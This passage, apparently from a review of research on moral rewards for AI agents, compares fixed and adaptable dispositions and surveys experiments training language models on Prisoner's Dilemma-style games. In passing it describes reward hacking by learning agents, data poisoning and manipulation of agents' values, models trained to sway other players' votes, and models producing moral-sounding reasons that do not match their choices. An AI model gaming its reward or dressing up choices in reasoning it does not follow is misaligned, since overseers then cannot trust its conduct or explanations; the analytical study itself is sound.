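In the paper's illustration, the payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and $b$ is 3. Without AI, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they expect others to cooperate at least half the time. If they make up 40% of the population, they can't expect that, so everyone defects and earns 1.

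With moral AI available, the model predicts that 70% of the conditional cooperators in this population adopt it, and that no selfish person does. The remaining conditional cooperators cooperate with moral AI users and defect against everyone else. The average payoffs are then:

| Person | Without AI | With moral AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator using moral AI | – | 1.20 |
| Conditional cooperator using unconstrained AI | 1 | 1.56 |
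| Selfish person | 1 | 2.12 |

Everyone earns more than before, but selfish people gain the most because they exploit moral AI users. Conditional cooperators still adopt moral AI because they also value the extra benefit of mutual cooperation. With that benefit included, both kinds of AI are worth 2.4 to them.

The model then assumes that preferences with higher material payoffs spread. Conditional cooperators become rarer, and fewer of them use moral AI, until their share falls to:

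$$x^* = \frac{P-S}{R+b-S} = \frac{1}{6}$$

At that point nobody uses moral AI, everyone defects and earns 1 again, and the decline stops with conditional cooperators at about 17% of the population. Without moral AI, their share would have stayed at 40%, because everyone would have defected and all types would have earned the same.

Two changes to the technology have opposite effects on the share of conditional cooperators. If people can see each other's AI only half the time, the commitment is worth less, people abandon it sooner, and the share stops falling at 1/3. If the moral AI leaves its user free to defect 10% of the time, it becomes slightly more attractive to adopt, and the share falls further, to about 15.5%.

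A right to refuse an interaction can stop the decline. If refusing is better than being exploited but worse than mutual cooperation, there is an equilibrium in which everybody uses moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Both types then earn 3. But Ao and Wu show that other equilibria still favour selfish people, so the right to refuse does not guarantee this outcome.

The result also depends on the moral AI cooperating with everyone. Suppose it cooperated only with other moral AIs and defected against unconstrained ones. Two people using it would earn 3 each when paired, and a selfish person with an unconstrained AI would earn only 1 when paired with one of them. Selfish people would then have reason to adopt the moral AI too, and would lose their advantage. Ao and Wu cite a 2004 result by Tennenholtz that programs that can inspect each other can sustain cooperation in a single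 round. The model is therefore a stronger warning about unconditional cooperation than about moral constraints in general. The argument is also purely mathematical, and it is an open question whether human preferences would respond to payoffs in this way, and how fast.

### The case for fixed dispositions

Predictability is one reason to keep a disposition fixed. Moral AI raises everyone's payoff in the 40% population because other people can rely on it to cooperate. They could not rely in the same way on an AI whose selfishness depended on its recent results, unless they could see those results too. A little unreliability is tolerable, since the AI that leaves its user free 10% of the time still brings about cooperation.

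But exploiters also benefit from predictability. A fixed reward doesn't guarantee predictable behavior either. For example, the Deontological agents learned to choose defectors as partners.

Fixed dispositions are also easier to verify. *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) notes that a clear set of rules makes it easier for regulators to oversee an AI system and impose penalties. If a disposition can change, a test result may soon be out of date. For example, the agent with a living cost of 2 points would pass a test for cooperation at the start and fail it 17 bad rounds later.

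A defender of adjustable parameters could reply that the adjustment rule is itself fixed and can be verified. If a designer limited that agent's selfishness to between 0.4 and 0.6, it would always cooperate at the original payoffs, because it defects only when its selfishness is above 2/3. It would also lose its protection against exploitation. This reply works for a rule that fits in two lines of code, but much less well for a norm stored in a neural network, because nobody can tell by inspecting the network what the agent would punish.

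Agents with changeable dispositions are also open to manipulation. Someone could make the Sugarscape agents more selfish by depriving them of resources, or make them more generous by supplying resources and then exploit that generosity. In a system that learns from public sanctions, a coordinated group could punish a harmless activity early on and let the bandwagon effect turn the prohibition into a norm. Tennant and colleagues describe a related danger, data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data.

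Fixed agents can also be exploited through gaps in their rules. An opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting can find and use the gap in the Deontological norm, and the norm will never adapt to close it. An agent with a fixed disposition also will not correct its designer's moral mistakes. If its principle is wrong, the agent will make the same error consistently, even if its behavior is predictable and easy to verify.

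Much of this disagreement is about who may change a disposition. The arguments from manipulation and verification are strongest against agents that revise their own values through experience, and weaker against changes that people make deliberately, with a record of what changed and why. *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, the last chapter of Chaput's thesis, describes a system that people can change in this way. Separate judging agents compute the learners' rewards from explicit moral values, using either logical rules or graphs of arguments. People can repair those rules if the learners exploit them. When moral values conflict, a user can specify which action to take, and the agent repeats it in similar situations.

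Chaput calls this work a proof of concept. The learners handled rewards from the judges, but they did less well than he had hoped with the logical rules, which he thinks may have been too simple. He and his colleagues also chose all the moral values themselves, although he argues that users, stakeholders and philosophers should help choose them.

### Fixed principles with learned behaviour

Tennant and colleagues argue for a hybrid of fixed principles and learning. They place methods on a continuum from "top-down", where people write every rule in advance, to "bottom-up", where a system infers its values from human behaviour or feedback. They think most existing work is too close to one end or the other.

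Purely top-down rules are hard to define, can contradict each other and may leave out preferences that people find difficult to put into words. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots must not harm people, but "harm" means different things in different settings. In one of his stories, two laws conflict and a robot stands still while its human colleagues are in danger.

Purely bottom-up systems can cover situations that nobody anticipated, but they need a lot of experience. They may also learn to earn high rewards without behaving well (reward hacking), or to defect in social dilemmas as Selfish agents do. In the hybrid approach, designers therefore state a moral principle explicitly, usually as a reward or a constraint, and let the agent learn how to act on it. The normative supervisor and the moral rewards discussed earlier are two of the paper's three examples.

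In the moral-reward version of the hybrid, an agent can learn new ways to satisfy its moral principle, but the principle is part of the reward and changes only if someone rewrites the formula. This flexibility is narrower than adapting to the evolving morality of a society, which Tennant and colleagues count as a strength of continual learning. If society came to believe that defecting against a past defector is wrong, for example, the Deontological agent would never learn this from its penalty. Tennant and colleagues regard the principles as interchangeable and say that choosing them is outside the scope of their paper.

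The hybrid doesn't remove reward hacking either, as the Deontological agents' choice of partners shows. But such a problem is easier to diagnose with an explicit principle than with values learned entirely from feedback, because the principle has a formula that researchers can check.

A hybrid system that people can revise seems the most defensible on this evidence, but it has a drawback that Tennant and colleagues do not discuss. To follow a revised principle, an agent must keep exploring after it has learned the current one, as Chaput's agents do. In the 2024 populations, such exploration made even trained Deontological agents break their norm by accident. An agent that stopped exploring would avoid these accidental violations but would find it much harder to learn to follow a new norm.

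## Moral rewards in language model agents

A designer can also train a language model with an explicit moral reward. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To use the model as an agent, a researcher describes the situation in a prompt and reads an action from the reply. The prompt is the state, and the model's probabilities for the possible replies are its policy. Unlike a tabular Q-learner, a language model already has tendencies from earlier training.

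### A payoff table in a prompt

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model with about two billion parameters, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs are those of the 2024 population study. Each round works as follows:

1. The model reads a prompt with the payoff table, both players' previous moves and the points they earned. The prompt calls the moves "action1" and "action2" and never mentions cooperation or the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the model cannot simply repeat what it has read about the game.
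2. The model replies with at most two tokens, enough for one of those names. Any other reply is illegal and earns −6.
3. A program computes the reward from the two players' moves.
4. After a small batch of rounds, an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes replies that earned more than expected more probable. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its original probabilities.

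A training run has 1,000 batches. Each batch has five rounds against Tit for Tat, or three against a second model that is also training, so a run has at most 5,000 rounds, half as many as the tabular agents played in 2023. The researchers ran each experiment with five random seeds. They also trained models against opponents that always cooperated, always defected or moved at random.

The experiments used four rewards: the game payoff, the Utilitarian sum of payoffs, the Deontological penalty (with ξ set to 3), and the game payoff minus that penalty. The prompt's stated goal was always the highest possible score for the model itself, so the moral rewards conflicted with the wording of the task.

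### What the models learned

The table shows how much more a model earns in a single round by cooperating than by defecting, and what it learned against Tit for Tat.

| Reward | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected | Learned conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game | −1 | −1 | Defects almost always |
| Utilitarian | 2 | 2 | Cooperates |
| Deontological | 3 | 0 | Almost never defects against a cooperator, and mostly cooperates |
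| Game and Deontological | 2 | −1 | Avoids defecting against a cooperator, and cooperates about half the time |

These results match the single-round incentives, even where longer-term incentives would favour a different choice. Like the tabular Selfish agents, the selfish model learned to defect against Tit for Tat. Tennant and colleagues call this a classic Nash equilibrium, but a patient player would earn more by cooperating. A likely cause is that training credited each move only with the reward from its own round, which amounts to a discount factor of 0.

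The model with the combined reward gets the highest reward by copying its opponent's last move. Each batch starts from a random pair of previous moves, and two agents that copy each other from there cooperate half the time on average. A consistent conditional cooperator would therefore split its moves evenly between cooperation and defection, as this model does.

The Deontological reward is the same for both moves after an opponent defects. In that situation, the model tended to cooperate during training but mostly defected in later tests with new action names and a random opponent. It followed its norm in both training and testing.

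When two models trained against each other, the results for the game and Deontological rewards were similar, while the Utilitarian and combined rewards led to slightly more defection.

To test whether a selfish model could be retrained, the researchers trained models on the game reward for 500 batches and then on a moral reward for another 500. The models moved back towards cooperation, though not as far as those trained on a moral reward from the start. The paper attributes the gap to the shorter moral training. It reports that the retrained models played similarly to the others at test time but fell further short of the moral standards. The paper uses "unlearning" to mean giving some principles priority over others, so the models may still retain the selfish strategy, and later training could bring it back.

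Telling the untrained model to be deontological or utilitarian had no visible effect, because the model rarely gave a legal answer. The comparison therefore does not show that training works better than instructions for a model that can follow the answer format.

### Transfer to other games

The researchers then tested the models on four other games against an opponent that moved at random. They renamed the moves "action3" and "action4", and measured "moral regret", the difference between the highest moral reward possible in a game and the reward the model received.

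Two of the games need explaining. In Bach or Stravinsky, both players want to choose the same action but disagree about which. In Defective Coordination, the players get 4 each if both "defect", 1 each if both "cooperate", and nothing otherwise. The table gives the average joint payoff of two simple policies against a random opponent, calculated from the published payoffs:

| Game | Always cooperate | Always defect | Highest possible | Shortfall from always cooperating |
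|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 | 6 | 17% |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 10% |
| Stag Hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 | 8 | 31% |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 50% |
| Defective Coordination | 1 | 4 | 8 | 88% |

The Utilitarian model cooperated almost all the time in every game. Its regret was lower in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, higher in the other three games and particularly high in Defective Coordination (last column). Defective Coordination is the only game in which a model that maximises the joint payoff would behave differently from one that always cooperates, and the Utilitarian model made the wrong choice there. Although its reward was consequentialist, it carried over its tendency to cooperate from training. Tennant and colleagues suggest that this happened because it trained only on a game in which mutual cooperation is best.

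The Deontological model transferred better, with very little regret in any game. But the Utilitarian model did just as well by the Deontological standard, since an agent that always cooperates never breaks the norm.

Some of what transferred may be a preference for a position in the table. Reversing the order of both the rows and the columns led the selfish models to choose "cooperate" about as often as they had chosen "defect", which made them appear more cooperative than the morally trained models. Swapping the meanings of the original action names had a similar effect. Reordering only the rows or only the columns made little difference.

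The models behaved much the same when sentences replaced the payoff table. Their choices became closer to random when the prompt described two flatmates deciding whether to clean, or named the Prisoner's Dilemma without giving payoffs, but they still leaned toward the behavior they were trained on. Selfish models also tended to exploit a cooperative opponent when the prompt mentioned a game and a previous move but no payoffs, so training on one game can affect behavior in largely unrelated situations.

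### Written rewards and human judgments

Most developers align language models using human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model on the reward model's scores. Direct preference optimisation trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Moral training can use the same update step as RLHF and differs mainly in where the reward comes from.

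Tennant and colleagues argue that human comparisons are expensive, often come from unrepresentative groups and leave the resulting values implicit. A written reward takes little compute, and anyone can read it. They concede that it must be specified for a particular environment, whereas human feedback can cover any subject people can discuss.

The case for transparency is strong for the reward but weaker for the trained model. The Utilitarian formula is explicit, but researchers needed a separate test to discover that the model had learned to cooperate regardless of the payoffs. The study did not train a comparison model on human preferences, so it provides no direct evidence that one method produces better conduct than the other. The methods can also be combined, since Gemma2-2b-it had already been trained to follow instructions before it received a moral reward.

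### Rewarding decisions and reasons

An and Du (2026) rewarded a model for both its decision and its reasoning in *MoralReason*, which first appeared in November 2025. They started with 680 written dilemmas, each with two options and no answer that human annotators agreed on. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned about each dilemma from utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethics standpoints and chose an option as the label for each standpoint. In one dilemma, a soldier finds a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian label is to kill him, and the other two are to refuse.

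These labels complicate the idea of a moral class. Nothing happens after the model chooses, so even the "utilitarian" reward depends on matching a label, not on any outcome. The model might learn to weigh consequences, but it might also learn which kinds of answers Claude labels utilitarian.

An and Du trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about four billion parameters, separately for each framework. They trained it on 119 dilemmas on which the frameworks disagreed and tested it on 50 others. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), sampled four answers to each prompt and made those with above-average rewards more probable. An answer received 3 points for the labelled decision, −1 for the other decision and −3 for an unclear one. It also received 0.3 points for each keyword associated with the framework, up to 2 points for these keywords.

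The researchers measured alignment with scores that add up to 1 across the three frameworks:

| Model | Utilitarian | Deontological | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Utilitarian training | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Deontological training | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Training for virtue ethics only lowered the model's score on that framework. An and Du think the training had little effect because the model already favoured virtue ethics.

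The researchers calculated the utilitarian score of 0.964 by passing each framework's rate of agreement with the model's choices through a softmax function, so it is not the share of choices that were utilitarian. Softmax can exaggerate differences, depending on a temperature setting that the paper does not report. At a temperature of 0.1, the gap between 0.964 and 0.014 would correspond to a difference of 42 percentage points in agreement, and at 0.2, to 85 points. The scores also come from the best point in each run. The utilitarian model was still improving at the last of its 150 steps, but the deontological model peaked at step 75 and then declined, so part of its gain may come from a lucky choice of when to measure.

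The results are good evidence that training shifted the model's decisions on dilemmas it had not seen, but weaker evidence that it had learned a principle, because the new dilemmas come from the same collection and have the same format. The order of the options may also have contributed to the results. In the labelled data, the deontological option comes first about 75% of the time, so a model that preferred the first option would look fairly deontological.

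### Reasoning or vocabulary

An and Du say that their keyword reward cannot produce superficial alignment, because a wrong decision with every keyword earns at most 1 point while a right decision with none earns 3. This is true when two such answers compete, but GRPO compares answers only within a group. Suppose all four answers make the wrong decision:

| Keywords used | 0 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
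| Total reward | −1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

The average is −0.05, so the algorithm makes the last answer more probable even though its decision is wrong. If all four decisions are right, an answer with no keywords becomes less probable, however good its reasoning. Keywords therefore determine which answers become more probable whenever all the answers reach the same decision.

Keyword counts also favour long answers. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) raises this concern about its own counts of moral words and repeats the analysis with a classifier that is less sensitive to length. The findings held up, but using keyword counts as a reward, rather than only to measure a model, gives the model an incentive to write more.

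The alignment score uses only the chosen options, so it does not test the reasoning. The paper also reports no run without the keyword reward, so it is unclear whether that reward helped. The experiment shows that the decisions changed, but not that the stated reasons produced them.

Independent evidence suggests that the two can separate. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected over 600 answers to six moral dilemmas from 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. Other language models classified the answers by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to abstract principles. About 86% of the answers fell in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for people. Models from 8 billion to several hundred billion parameters averaged between stages 5 and 6,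 and asking a model to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

Most models' choices broadly matched their reasons. But some models, most noticeably GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave high-stage reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues call the general pattern "moral ventriloquism" and suggest that alignment training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development behind it.

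Their evidence that models use the language of moral reasoning is stronger than their evidence that the reasoning itself is missing. Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons for a choice, and people can defend either choice in his dilemmas with reasons from several stages, so it is hard to call a choice itself "lower-stage". The researchers acknowledge that their behavioural results cannot establish the cause, and that the judging models may be biased towards lofty language. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises mixed findings. Researchers can read moral categories from a model's internal activity, which suggests that its moral language reflects more than word choice, but they have also found gaps between a model's abstract principles and its concrete judgments.

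A better test of MoralReason would change one fact and keep the rest of the wording the same. If the wounded soldier will never fight again, the main utilitarian reason for killing him disappears, so the utilitarian model should change its decision. A deontological model that refuses to kill anyone who cannot fight should refuse in both versions. A model that had learned only the vocabulary could still write fluent reasons, but there would be no particular reason to expect its decision to change.

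### Models without this training

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (May 2025) introduces MoralSim, a framework that tests how language models behave without a moral reward designed for the game. Nine models each played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, in a neutral version and in three business settings where cooperating was the ethical choice. The opponent always cooperated or always defected. The table gives average cooperation, counting partial contributions in the public goods game proportionally.

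| Model | Neutral version | Moral settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Every model cooperated more when the setting gave it a moral reason, but none did so consistently. Cooperating lowered a model's payoff. In rounds where a payoff below a threshold could end the game, GPT-4o-mini stayed above the threshold only 52% of the time in the moral settings, while Qwen3-235B-A22B always did. Rewording the prompts changed the cooperation rates of GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 by only about 2 percentage points on average.

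The score counts cooperation with a constant defector as the moral choice, so these percentages do not measure how moral a model is. A conditional cooperator would score about 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56% and matched its opponent's previous move 76% of the time, more often than any other model. Its opponent's behaviour was also the best predictor of its own behaviour, so its middling score may reflect reciprocity more than indifference to ethics.

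Most models cooperated least in the setting about privacy, where two companies choose whether to train on data that violates users' privacy. If only one does so, it takes 75% of the new users. Their joint profit is then the same as when both respect privacy, so the Utilitarian formula for two players would not favour either choice against a cooperative rival. The payoffs do not include the harm to users. The other setting with outside victims, about an environmentally harmful cleaning product, had the second-lowest cooperation. The researchers offer a different explanation, that the players in these two settings are competitors, while in the third they are business partners.

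Studies from 2026 suggest that cooperation can also be a fixed habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026) placed language models in a group that had to contribute enough to avoid a collective loss. Most contributed about their fair share regardless of how likely the loss was, even when there was no risk. When researchers asked in separate calls which choice was better, several models correctly changed their answers as the risk changed, but they still contributed the same amount. Their behavior looks more like norm-following than consequentialism, although they could evidently judge the consequences. The paper also warns that when every player is a copy of the same model, an agent that responds to the stakes can produce the same pattern of play as one that follows a fixed rule.

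According to the subtitle of *The Memory Curse* (May 2026), longer recall erodes cooperative intent. The paper tested seven models, including Gemma-3-12B, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.3-70B, with histories of 0 to 80 past rounds. The morally trained Gemma model saw only one past round, so its behavior with a longer history would need a separate test.

### Several models learning together

Language models may stop cooperating if they are trained further on their own payoffs. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used a multi-agent version of GRPO to train several open models in pairs on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two games about dividing items, one of which let players exchange messages. In all three games, the models' rewards fell to the level of greedy play. The researchers also tested GPT-OSS-120B without further training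 and with little reasoning, and it was so cooperative that the greedy models could exploit it. Selfish tabular learners had exploited unconditional cooperators in the same way.

One possible response is to change each model's reward to the sum of all the players' rewards, which is the Utilitarian reward. Piche and colleagues define this variant too, but their main proposal leaves the rewards alone and changes how the models learn from them. An action's *advantage*, $A$, is how much better it did than the agent's average. Ordinary training reinforces an action at step $t$ in proportion to player 1's own advantage, $A_t^1$. Their method, Advantage Alignment, adds a second term:

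$$A_t^1 + \beta\gamma A_t^2 \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k^1$$

Here $A_t^2$ is the other player's advantage and β sets the strength of the new term. The sum measures how well recent play has gone for player 1. Training favours actions that help the other player when it has gone well and actions that hurt them when it has gone badly. The method needs both players' rewards during training but not afterwards. Models trained this way earned more collectively than the greedy ones, and a greedy model trained against a fixed copy of such a model did not learn to exploit it.

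*CoopEval* (April 2026) also avoids moral rewards, but it changes the game instead of the learning rule. It tests six models in four social dilemmas with added mechanisms meant to make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents.

Reward design still matters when a model interacts with other agents. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (October 2026) trained models on games such as Avalon, where players have hidden roles. Training made the models better at inferring roles and predicting decisions. In controlled tasks, they learned to sway other players' votes when the reward explicitly included this influence.

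With Advantage Alignment, an agent's class by design also differs from its class by behaviour. The agent is Selfish by design because its reward is its own payoff. But it cooperates with cooperators and punishes greedy players, so an observer could easily think it follows a norm of reciprocity.
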